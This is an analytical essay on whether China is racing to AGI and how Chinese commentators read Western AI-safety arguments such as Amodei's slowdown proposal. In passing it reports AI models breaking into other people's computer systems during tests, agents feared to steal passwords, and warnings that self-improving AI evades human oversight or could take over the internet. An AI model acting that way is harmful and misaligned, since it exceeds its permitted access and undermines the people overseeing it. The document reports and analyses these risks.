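The Believer also cites Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI. In February 2025, Gao wrote in *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak to strong AI, and he called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had just met Xi and Premier Li Qiang. The Skeptic replies that makers of hardware and cars got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and that the policy that followed focused on putting AI into phones and computers. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". Baidu, the search company, had waited months for a licence to open its chatbot to the public, a delay that a government in a hurry would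 presumably have avoided.

One of the Believer's arguments, which goes unanswered, is that prominent Chinese thinkers must consider AGI possible because they have warned that it could threaten human existence. That is a fair point about those thinkers, but a person who fears AGI may well want nobody to race for it.

ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better case, especially on government policy, but warned that the situation could change quickly. It said two signs of a change would be a radical concentration of resources by the state or large investors and a different tone in public statements.

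### What the official texts say about general AI

Official references to general AI since 2023 are few enough to list.

| Date | Text or meeting | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Politburo meeting | The leaders call for its development |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Xi doesn't mention it |
| August 2025 | AI+ plan | No direct reference |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030 | One clause encourages people to "explore" paths to it |
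| March 2026 | Annual government work report | No mention |

The AI+ plan is the economic programme with the adoption targets for 2027 and 2030. Its name stands for AI plus manufacturing, AI plus scientific research, and so on through the economy. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* presents large-scale adoption as the main difference between China's approach and those of Europe and the United States. Officials who have to meet such targets will care how many factories and hospitals use AI, and a model somewhat closer to human intelligence doesn't help them much. The newsletter High Capacity notes that the plan doesn't mention AGI, and that Xi didn't either at the April 2025 session, where he called AI a strategic technology that would lead a new industrial transformation. He did call for a national mobilisation at that session, but MERICS's *China aims for self-reliance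 in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi* says its purpose was self-reliance.

The Five-Year Plan shows that China is competing. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the 2021 plan. In comments that DigiChina collected in March 2026, he also pointed to its military language, such as a call to "storm heavily fortified positions", and its references to "fierce international competition". He found it strikingly similar to the Trump administration's AI plan.

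The single clause on general AI is harder to interpret. Johanna Costigan, writing in the same collection, translates the term as "general-purpose AI" and reads the clause as a modest, long-term aim, since it appears in the five-year plan but not in the one-year work report. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, translates it as "AGI". She argues that the drafters must have meant something other than general-purpose large models, because the plan's next sentence uses a separate term, 通用大模型, for those.

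Qian's reading of the wording is the more convincing one. But it shows only that the drafters had in mind something beyond today's models, not that they meant a machine equal to a person or expect one by 2030. "Explore" is also one of the weakest verbs a planner can choose. Qian, who works at the Oxford China Policy Lab, doesn't claim more than this. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

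### Adoption as a road to AGI

A serious objection to treating AI+ as evidence against AGI ambitions is that some Chinese scientists think the way to reach AGI is to put AI to work in the physical world. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes developers in Wuhan who hope that data from all of a city's activity will help general AI emerge, with each round of use improving the system. On this view, using AI in factories and hospitals under the AI+ plan is part of AGI research.

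Qian found versions of the idea among company founders, academics and the heads of state laboratories. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Beijing company Zhipu, has described it as a loop. Engineers build a "brain" that handles language and images and can predict how the world will respond to an action, then give it hands and feet. It acts, learns from the results, changes itself and acts again. This loop is much slower when it runs through robots and real objects than when it runs entirely in software. American executives speak of months, but the Chinese scientists Qian quotes tend to imagine something far more gradual.

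Qian also thinks the theory suits China's circumstances suspiciously well. China is short of advanced chips but has many robot factories, so it is convenient to believe that AGI needs a body. She says the American belief that AGI needs computing power is just as convenient, because Americans have plenty of chips.

China's top leaders have heard from an expert who takes AGI seriously. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 session, and he understands AGI as machines that can perceive and adapt to the physical and social world. Xi nonetheless left the term out of his remarks, which suggests that he either didn't think AGI was urgent or preferred not to say that he did.

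### Money and chips

ChinaTalk's investment figures from early 2025 are now out of date, but they show a very large gap between China and the United States. Alibaba had just promised 380 billion yuan over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year, for data centres and other AI hardware, the largest investment of its kind by a private Chinese company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together spent $206 billion in 2024. The state-owned Bank of China announced a trillion yuan over five years, or $28 billion a year, but that also had to cover robots, biomanufacturing and new materials. The American Stargate project aimed to spend $100 billion a year on computing alone.

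The two debaters disagree about why China has not built giant clusters. The Believer blames American export controls and thinks China would build the clusters if it had the chips. The Skeptic answers that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several giant clusters, but scattered them among small data centres that often stood half idle. He concludes that China didn't build giant clusters because it didn't believe in AGI.

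Later evidence supports the Skeptic's claim that China's chips are scattered, but not the Skeptic's explanation for it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that China's cloud utilisation was about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. She attributed this to local governments rushing to build data centres to meet regional targets, and to state firms and government agencies keeping their own servers. Officials trying to meet those targets would have scattered the chips in the same way whatever policymakers in Beijing thought about AGI.

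By mid-2026, Chinese AI companies were finding it easier to raise money. In July, Zhipu raised HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) in a single share sale, more than the total value of any major Chinese AI start-up in early 2025, with the possible exception of DeepSeek. But advanced chips were still scarce. Chinese practitioners told Asia Society's researchers at the World AI Conference that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that Chinese companies still trained their leading models largely on foreign hardware, through partners abroad. As long as chips are scarce, low spending on computing isn't enough to determine how much China's leaders want AGI, because they would be short of chips either way.

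### Recursive self-improvement in Chinese laboratories

The Believer's case about the companies has improved the most. It was already respectable in early 2025, by which time Liang had said of DeepSeek "Our destination is AGI" and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI had called AGI the only thing worth doing for the next ten years. Robin Li of Baidu disagreed, saying that nobody yet knew how to reach that level. During 2026 the companies began to describe a method for reaching AGI, the same one American laboratories were using.

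In March, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's AI model, told the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that the room was full of senior policymakers and investors, so officials have heard the idea.

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, has gone furthest. In July its founder, Tang Jie, wrote to employees about a new programme, and TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reported the letter in English. According to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), an article that compares Zhipu to Anthropic, the company will concentrate its resources for two years on tasks that take an AI hours or weeks, teams of AI agents that run themselves, models that train themselves completely, and safety. Chinese chip shares were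 falling heavily when the press reported the letter on 13 July, and *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) contrasted the letter with the usual hunt for quick profits.

Tang announced a first result on 17 September. In two weeks, an agent running on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model had done most of the work of moving a smaller model onto Chinese-made chips, making the system 3.2 times as productive. Tang thought the speed mattered less than how his engineers had set up the work, 吕 (2026) reported in *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*. They had built checks at several levels so that the agent could tell whether each step had succeeded, and every task it completed could then be used to train its successor. He said that full recursive self-improvement was still a long way off but that a small loop was running. The work ran on a cluster of 100,000 chips, according to the headline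 of *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (澎湃新闻 [*The Paper*], 2026). In early 2025 the Skeptic had said that nobody in China was building a cluster that large. By November Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it would make AI harder for people to oversee, according to Li (2026) in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*.

Tencent presented its Hy4 Preview model as the first to take part in its own development from start to finish. Less than two months later, its researchers published a training method called Terminal-RSI, which 字母榜's *用阿里当基座，腾讯混元实现了“小RSI”* (2026) explains. A model tries to complete software tasks by typing commands on an isolated computer. It keeps only the attempts that pass every check and writes a manual from them. A second agent checks the manual for leaked answers, and the model must then repeat the task on a fresh machine using the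 manual. After two training cycles, a fairly small model from Alibaba, Tencent's rival, rose from 0% to almost 20% on a hard test, level with GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers hadn't tried the method on a large model.

In September, researchers from leading universities and technology companies published a five-stage plan titled "The Last AI Built by Humans", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

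Companies can automate AI research, as American race writing predicts, without sharing its assumption that whoever does so first will leave everyone else behind. Programmers automate programming because it saves them work, whatever they believe about AGI. Qian gives two examples from before "recursive self-improvement" became a fashionable term. In September 2025 a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai described a system that had found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days, and in February 2026 the company MiniMax said that AI wrote 80% of its new code. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement. Part of what changed in 2026 was therefore vocabulary, and a company like Zhipu that has shares to sell has an obvious reason to use a term that excites investors.

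The people doing this work also don't talk as if the first to finish will take everything. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", and *Tencent's AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a 'long-term game'* (Deng, 2026) reports that he isn't troubled by being behind. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a collection of interviews with a dozen experts published in September, Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms care more about AGI and self-improvement than most people believe. Yet he adds that they see themselves as fast followers, who can leave the Americans to solve the hard problems of safety and then use the solutions. A fast follower wants AGI but is content to let someone else reach it first, so by his description even the most ambitious Chinese companies aren't racing to AGI.

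### AGI as a good employee

Chinese companies may also mean something less dramatic by AGI than Aschenbrenner or Amodei do. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Asia Society's Alvin Wang Graylin found that the laboratories defined it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and saw it as one long-term goal among several. Eddie Wu of Alibaba described it in business terms in 2025, arguing that AGI would create the world's largest industry because it would do more than 80% of what people can do, and wages make up half of the world economy.

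jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong from November, suggests that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", ASI being artificial superintelligence. In other words, they expect machines that can do a person's job but not machines that leave all people far behind. If that is right, it explains a good deal. A company that is a year late with an artificial employee loses customers, as it would with any product. A country that is a year late with superintelligence might, on Aschenbrenner's account, lose its ability to defend itself. People who expect only the employee have much less reason to race.

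The post offers this as an impression, and there are exceptions. Tang had spoken of research on superintelligence by early 2025. *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, an August 2026 opinion piece from the financial news service Yicai Global, describes the world's leading laboratories as already turning from AGI to superintelligence, though with many obstacles ahead. The distinction may also not last, because a company that gets a model to train its own successor will soon have to ask where the process stops.

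### Whose race?

ChinaTalk ended its debate by criticising the question "Is China racing to AGI?" for treating China as a single actor, when its founders dream of AGI and its officials want practical results. The founders don't sound like managers of a national project. In January 2026, leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent discussed the year ahead at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit held by Zhipu and Tsinghua University (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). Zhipu's Tang Jie asked the government there for better business conditions and less pressure on start-ups, according to Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Local officials support AI companies because their superiors judge them on jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability.

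But the state and the laboratories are connected. Qian describes state-backed laboratories that justify research on AGI as a contribution to AI+, which is vague enough to cover almost anything. Public money can therefore pay for AGI research even if no one in the leadership has decided that it should. Scientists may also influence policy. Qian notes that the Five-Year Plan's list of promising fields, which includes AI agents, robots and swarms, closely matches what Chinese AI scientists had already been saying in speeches on AGI.

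At the end of 2026, ChinaTalk's two signs give mixed results. Some resources have moved towards the centre. The Five-Year Plan provides for a national computing network and raises the possibility of "ultra-large" clusters, and the state now owns part of DeepSeek. But the network is meant to send work to idle data centres, which is nearly the opposite of reserving the best chips for one enormous training run. As for tone, the plan's clause on AGI is new, and in November the Party journal *Qiushi* warned that runaway AI could threaten human survival, but neither calls for China to reach AGI first.

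Matt Sheehan, whose work on how Chinese regulations come about appeared earlier, told Thompson that Americans fit every new model and every solved mathematical problem into a story that ends in AGI, and ask how close that end is. He thinks China's leaders look at the same events without that ending in mind. Thompson compares this to religion, with Americans as monotheists about AI and the Chinese as polytheists who also believe in cars and energy. The comparison doesn't quite fit what Sheehan says, because he also calls AI "far and away" the technology that China's leaders care about most, though they can care most about AI without expecting it to lead to AGI.

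### The race metaphor and the decisive advantage

On 28 September 2026, just after Xi's visit to Washington, the state-run English-language magazine *Beijing Review* published a column rejecting the word "race". In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, the Brazilian sociologist Edemilson Paraná (2026) argues that the metaphor hides how much AI depends on researchers, suppliers and open software that cross borders, and that it is used in the United States to argue for more data centres and lighter regulation. He acknowledges the rivalry and writes that AI has become too important for strategic competition to soften.

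A signed column by a foreigner in a magazine for foreigners is weak evidence of what the leadership thinks. Beijing would also have reason to play down a race if it were running one, as the Believer remarked about Ding's statement in 2025. The Five-Year Plan is a better guide, because its main readers are the Chinese officials who have to carry it out. It contains plenty of the competitive language that the column plays down, so one can't accuse its drafters of hiding competition to reassure Americans. But it mentions AGI in only one clause. The column and the Plan differ in how much they stress competition, but neither contains a strategy for winning a race to AGI.

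Evidence that China seeks a decisive advantage is even weaker. The Five-Year Plan refers to winning the "strategic initiative", and Gao uses the military term "commanding height", but neither phrase necessarily implies a lead that would end the competition. In Asia Society's report on the July conference, Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, reads Xi's speech there as implicitly rejecting the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive, because he built his whole vision of AI around openness. If Xi believed in such a lead, he would be unlikely to urge Chinese companies to share their know-how with the world. That argument will be much weaker if Beijing does restrict foreign access to China's best models.

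The fear of a decisive Chinese advantage is easier to document in Washington. Sheehan told Thompson that Bessent expects a China with superintelligence to be able to destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient. Sheehan says nuclear security specialists find this very hard to accept. But he thinks both countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be safer if both slowed down but neither dares to slow down alone. That dilemma can arise if each government merely fears falling behind, even if neither believes in a decisive advantage. Chinese military planners don't publish their discussions, and the civilian leadership's public texts can't show what the planners believe.

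## Are Western safety arguments read in China as cover for containment?

When Amodei asked the leading AI companies in September 2026 to slow down, *Global Times* wrote that his real aim was to hold China back. This is the cover reading, the view that a safety argument is a pretext for keeping a rival behind. Chinese writers call the hidden purpose containment, meaning the use of export controls and similar measures to hold back a rival's technology.

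Many people in China that month read Western safety arguments as cover for containment, but they disagreed about Amodei's sincerity. Some critics thought he was pretending to worry about AI, while others thought he meant it and also wanted to hurt Chinese companies. The foreign ministry, which speaks with more authority than any of these critics, did not commit to either view.

### The quarrel over distillation

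Chinese experts had already developed much of the argument in a dispute about distillation before Amodei wrote his essay. In spring 2026, a US House committee published "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must", a report on China's AI. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were coordinating their response to the distillation of their models.

Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar whom *Global Times* later quoted on Anthropic's motives, discussed distillation in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (Xiao, 2026), first published in the *South China Morning Post* on 22 April. She notes that distillation is a common technique, that its legal status is unclear, and that American companies have used similar methods on one another. In her account, this engineering question became one of national security when some American politicians and companies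 began to argue that distilled models could be used for cyberattacks, disinformation or military purposes.

Xiao thinks the same thing has happened to American AI policy as a whole. She says it used to focus mostly on ethical risks and harm from algorithms and now focuses mostly on strategic competition, while the language of safety remains but is "increasingly fused with national security considerations". She was writing in English, so she could separate safety from security, which *anquan* combines.

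She expects that if governments keep using standards and controls to raise barriers, the leading countries will consolidate their position and developing countries will depend on a few foreign companies and their rules. She wants to stop "security narratives from becoming tools of exclusion", but she does not accuse anyone of lying, and she leaves open whether the House committee's charges are true.

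Her account of the change in Washington is persuasive, but it does not show that the change was unjustified. Distillation can be both a commercial loss and a security problem, because a company can copy a model's abilities without copying its safeguards. She also points out that American companies distill one another's models, but this does not prove that Americans who object only when a Chinese company does it are protecting their market. They could equally be afraid of the Chinese military.

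Anthropic was prominent in this dispute. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company urged tighter export controls in July because Chinese rivals were using unauthorised distillation to close the gap. Anthropic had also published a paper with two scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the CCP to catch up.

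A few days before Amodei's essay, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation and that the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

The commerce ministry also called American conduct further proof of a pursuit of "technological hegemony in AI". Stan presents that remark as a reply to Amodei, which makes her account of Beijing's response sound considerably harsher. The remark was almost certainly about the distillation dispute, since the Global Times report she took it from dates the ministry's statement to the days before Amodei's essay came out.

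### Twelve days in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support in less than a day. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if companies spent it on safety research. He also promised that a coordinated slowdown would work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". To protect that lead, he asked Washington for the measures against China described earlier.

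*Global Times* responded on Sunday with an editorial that called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China". It said the real agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", in The Straits Times's translation. *Global Times* also ran a commentary in Chinese on the same theme, with a headline about America's "tech right" and its Cold War script (剧本, translated as "playbook" in some English reports). By late afternoon, the Beijing Party newspaper 北京日报 had republished it as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). The commentary opens by saying that Amodei's proposal only looked like a campaign against "involution", the Chinese word for exhausting competition that leaves nobody better off, and that it had torn the mask off some people in American technology. Beijing has used the anti-involution slogan to restrain price wars among Chinese companies.

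American politicians rejected the slowdown on the same Sunday. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety, and warned that losing the edge to China would be a national security threat. On Monday Trump called the demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America, the Associated Press reported.

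When a journalist asked about the essay on Monday, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, and that everyone should promote open and inclusive development of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). His response was much milder than the editorial. In the words Xinhua quotes, Guo does not mention chips, accuse anyone of pretending to care about safety, or reject a slowdown. It isn't clear what he meant by "fear-mongering". The Associated Press took him to mean Amodei's warnings about China, but the term could also cover Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet.

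Guo's caution matters because his is the only ministry statement that clearly answers the essay. The head of the Ministry of State Security had accused "certain nations" on Sunday of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. That is close to calling safety arguments a cover for containment, but the accusation was general. The explicit claim that Amodei's safety argument conceals a plan to contain China came from a newspaper and individual commentators.

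Their commentary continued until Xi and Trump met in Washington on 24 September. That day, Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) republished another *Global Times* article, in which three more experts extended the argument.

### What the experts objected to

The seven experts *Global Times* quoted in these articles made quite different complaints, though someone who read only the headlines would think they agreed.

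Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, accused Amodei of contradicting himself. Xiang said Amodei admits that a global slowdown will need China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and openly hopes to widen the American lead. Xiang described the position fairly, but the two aims do not strictly contradict each other. During the Cold War, Western governments kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on nuclear missiles with it. Amodei's plan faces a practical difficulty because it asks China to accept a lasting disadvantage, whereas the Soviet Union could sign those agreements as a rough equal. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the same problem with the Associated Press, asking, if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power,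 "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Xiao stressed commercial rivalry. Many Chinese companies release open models, which anyone can download and run, and these compete with Anthropic's closed models on cost and performance, and for the loyalty of programmers worldwide. She told *Global Times* that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American technology to protect his own company's advantage. The conflict of interest is real, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of hundreds of billions of dollars, and cheap Chinese models threaten those valuations.

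Liu Shaoshan, who runs research on robots at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, argued that the whole AI industry has a short-term incentive to make AI look more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. Once people believe that AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, he said, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Governments listen to it, new competitors find it harder to enter the market, and its value rises. A supposed threat from China adds to the effect. Liu's argument explains why a company might exaggerate, but it doesn't show that Amodei's company did, and Liu himself said that people should take the long-term risks seriously. Warnings about uncontrollable AI also invite regulation, which a company would have little reason to want if it had invented the danger.

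Liu's suspicion is common in the United States too. *Global Times* could quote the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. It could also quote an article in *The Atlantic* that described sceptics who saw the essay as a marketing pitch. The Chinese critics adopted an American complaint about commercial motives and added the accusation of containment.

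Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, made almost the opposite complaint in comments to Chen (2026) for the *Global Times* report *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. He thought containing China was taking up so much of Washington's attention that safety and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside". This complaint fits Trump and Johnson much better than Amodei, and it assumes that the risks are real. Chen assumes so too. The report lists four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other people's computer systems during tests, and it points out that declaring a winner in AI would not make such risks disappear. But like Xiao in the April commentary, Xin also worried that AI rules could be used to lock in the advantages some countries already have.

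Ma Jihua, Li Yong and Zhou Mi, the experts in the 24 September article, argued that the American dispute about a slowdown was superficial because both sides were protectionist. Ma, a technology analyst, said officials wanted to keep American dominance and companies talked of slowing down to put pressure on China. He predicted that none of them would slow down, since "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li, of the China Association of International Trade, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose enormous investments had not given them a decisive edge. Zhou, who works at the commerce ministry's research institute, said Americans assume that a country that gets ahead of them will push them down, because they would do the same.

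These three critics come closest to saying that the safety concern is false, and they also say the least about AI itself. Two of them work at institutes concerned with trade. From a trade perspective, a rule that protects an established company looks like protectionism, whatever reason its supporters give.

### A nationalist who believed him

Outside the news pages of *Global Times*, the argument that safety is a cover for containment took more elaborate forms. *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (胡, 2026) called Amodei's slowdown a cage for Chinese AI. Its writer, Hu Xijin, edited *Global Times* until 2021 and is still one of China's best-known nationalist commentators. He began by saying that he had seen people in Chinese technology circles take Amodei's essay as a sincere attempt to protect humanity, that he respected them, and that he believed Amodei did want to reduce the risk.

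According to Hu, Amodei was trying to solve two problems at once. The first was that American companies had accumulated chips faster than they had learned to control what they built with them, and their agents really were doing dangerous things in the laboratory. Hu said almost everyone he knew who used a popular AI agent had installed it on a separate computer, for fear that it would steal their bank passwords. The second problem was that Chinese models were only three to six months behind and much cheaper, and companies across China were putting them to work. A slowdown would deal with the first problem, but the second required chip controls, which only the American government could impose.

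Hu's version is more plausible than the editorial's because it doesn't assume a secret motive. He says Amodei's wish to hold China back is public, and anyone can confirm this by reading the essay.

Li Yuhua offered a third version on 17 September in *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴* (2026), which the business and technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reprinted from a WeChat account. The title calls the slowdown a "Hongmen banquet", meaning an invitation that is really a trap, after a feast in 206 BC at which one Chinese warlord's men planned to murder his rival. Li thinks Anthropic endorsed the slowdown to turn its own safety methods into the industry standard, OpenAI because it needs a break from spending, and Musk because he wants time to catch up.

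In Li's view, China then has two bad choices. If it refuses to join a common slowdown, Americans will accuse it of shirking its responsibility for global safety. If it joins, the agreement will need model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside inspectors, and the rules for these will probably start from existing American practice. Li's argument doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere. Negotiators would find this objection the hardest to answer, because somebody has to write the standard that any agreement needs if both sides are to check it.

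### The argument and its weak points

Put as an argument, the strict form of the cover reading goes like this:

1. Amodei asks for a slowdown and for measures against China in the same plan.
2. The measures against China do nothing for safety.
3. Anthropic and the United States would gain from those measures.
4. Therefore the purpose of the safety argument is to win support for the measures.

The first premise is true, and the third is at least very likely. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Amodei tries to show that it is false by arguing that a longer lead over China gives American companies more time for safety work.

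Chinese readers could find part of this reasoning in their own press. The nationalist news site Guancha (观察者网) complains in the title of *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) that Americans always drag China into the debate over slowing AI. But the article also reports that Amodei insists on strict verification because China would gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States greatly limited its own AI, believing that China would do the same, and China then did not.

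Amodei's explanation works only if Chinese developers would be less careful than American ones. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that Amodei offers no evidence for this. Shultz, an American journalist who likes the idea of outside evaluators but not the measures against China, also doubts Amodei's claim that American companies are themselves "carefully preventing" the risks, because they keep admitting to incidents. Neither the second premise nor Amodei's reason for rejecting it is proven. The measures may even reduce safety if they make China less willing to cooperate. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, wants a deal and thinks the United States should use threats to get it, but accepts that Beijing will not agree to stay permanently in second place.

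Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a person can want both to make AI safe and to contain China. The strict form of the argument also explains several facts badly.

Amodei did not need safety arguments as cover for chip controls, because he asked for the controls openly. He did so in January, without asking for any slowdown, in an essay where he compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* reported. His company publicly asked for them again in July. Both times, he gave rivalry with China as a reason. Safety arguments might still make the requests more respectable abroad.

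A slowdown is also a strange way to contain China, since it gives Chinese companies a chance to catch up. Some Western critics, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, attacked the plan for that reason. By Amodei's own reasoning, he could ask American companies to slow down more if China were not competing with them.

Trump and Johnson both rejected the essay's main proposal. If the American government had been using safety as a cover, one would expect them to welcome the essay. Their reaction is therefore good evidence that the government was not doing so, but weak evidence about Amodei, who might still have hoped to persuade them. The experts in the article of 24 September answered that supporters and opponents of a slowdown share the aim of keeping ahead of China. This accurately describes what Amodei, Trump and Johnson have said. But if asking for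 a slowdown and refusing one both count as containment, no American action could be evidence against the theory.

Finally, Amodei's plan would bind the companies that support it, starting with his own. By November he could report that Anthropic's outside evaluators had started work and that the company had voluntarily taken first steps towards the limits he wanted Congress to impose. Whether Ma was right that nobody would really slow down remains an open question, because letting in inspectors harms a company less than falling behind a competitor.

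The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks. Amodei promised that companies would not lose their commercial advantage, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China and could slow down without losing much. Parrack meant this to reassure Americans, but to a suspicious reader in Beijing it suggests that the Americans would be giving up very little. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, raised a related doubt in remarks relayed by Guancha, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down by themselves if they think their models are dangerous. Amodei would reply that a company slowing down alone just hands the lead to a less careful one, which is reasonable, but a company with no intention of slowing down would say the same.

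The claim that Amodei's concern for safety is a pretence therefore has little support. Hu's claim that Amodei wants safety and also wants to keep China behind is true. Xiao, Xin and Li Yuhua are mostly concerned with what governments will do with safety rules once they exist, and Amodei's sincerity can't settle that question.

### Why the January essay had a milder reception

Chinese coverage of Amodei's January essay was mostly neutral, even though he used harsher language about the Communist Party in it and called for the same ban on chip sales. Several things had changed by September that may explain the different reaction.

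The choice of outlet explains much of the difference in tone between the January and September coverage. Commercial technology media produced nearly all of the January coverage, while *Global Times* led the response in September. If the outlet explained the whole difference, technology accounts would have stayed calm in September, and some did. 新浪网's *Anthropic CEO 万字长文* (2026), a summary that reached the news portal Sina on 16 September after passing through two technology accounts, led with the forecast that AI might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and presented Amodei's main point as the need to slow down. The people in technology circles whom Hu gently corrected had evidently read the essay the same way. The commercial site Huxiu is an exception because it published one of the most suspicious articles, although it took the text from elsewhere. The choice of outlet also does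 not explain why *Global Times*, apparently uninterested in January, wrote about Amodei for days in September.

**The policy requests.** A call for chip controls can't be the reason by itself, because the January essay also contained one. But by September Amodei had become more specific. He asked for action against distillation days after the American agencies had made their accusation, and he predicted by how many years his measures would widen the lead. He also added a final step to his plan, an agreement with authoritarian governments, which could one day bind China directly. A Chinese editor could cut the passages on China from the January essay and still have a coherent essay about the dangers of AI. That would have been harder in September, because those passages set the limits of the slowdown.

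The essay may have been timed for the summit between Xi and Trump, which was due twelve days after it appeared and had AI governance on the agenda. Beijing had an obvious interest in establishing beforehand that it would not discuss safety on terms that kept it behind. The newspaper was rude and the ministry restrained, which fits this explanation, but that is also how the two normally behave. The timing is the only evidence, and a government preparing for a friendly visit could just as well have told its newspapers to keep quiet.

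Amodei's greater prominence seems the best explanation for why *Global Times* took notice at all. In January he was the head of a successful company who had written a long essay. In September the heads of rival companies backed him within a day and the American president argued against him. Shultz thought the September essay had reached a far larger audience than Amodei's earlier ones, which mostly attracted people who already followed AI. Amodei's requests now looked as if they might become American policy, so a state newspaper had a reason to answer them. The recent quarrel over distillation helps to explain why its response was so angry.

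One essay can't separate these causes, because they all changed together. A better test would be an equally prominent Western appeal for safety with no call for measures against China. The nearest example is Bernie Sanders's panel of April 2026, which attracted much less attention than Amodei's essay, although two Chinese academics agreed to speak at it.

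## Where does Chinese concern about losing control of AI come from, and is it sincere?

The two Chinese academics on Bernie Sanders's panel, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, belong to a small group of scientists and policy scholars who have warned about uncontrollable AI for years. The group took many of its ideas from Western researchers and developed some with them. Party documents now contain several of the same ideas, mixed with older worries about social disorder and hostile propaganda. The scientists' concern looks sincere, but the leadership's is harder to judge because the leaders have so far given up very little on account of it.

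### The scientists

A few Chinese scientists began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Gao Wen, a scientist who had briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote one of the clearest early statements of this concern in 2021 with Huang Tiejun and other colleagues. As *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) summarises their argument, an AGI capable of recursive self-improvement could set off an "intelligence explosion" that left human abilities far behind. They concluded that unless people had prepared countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

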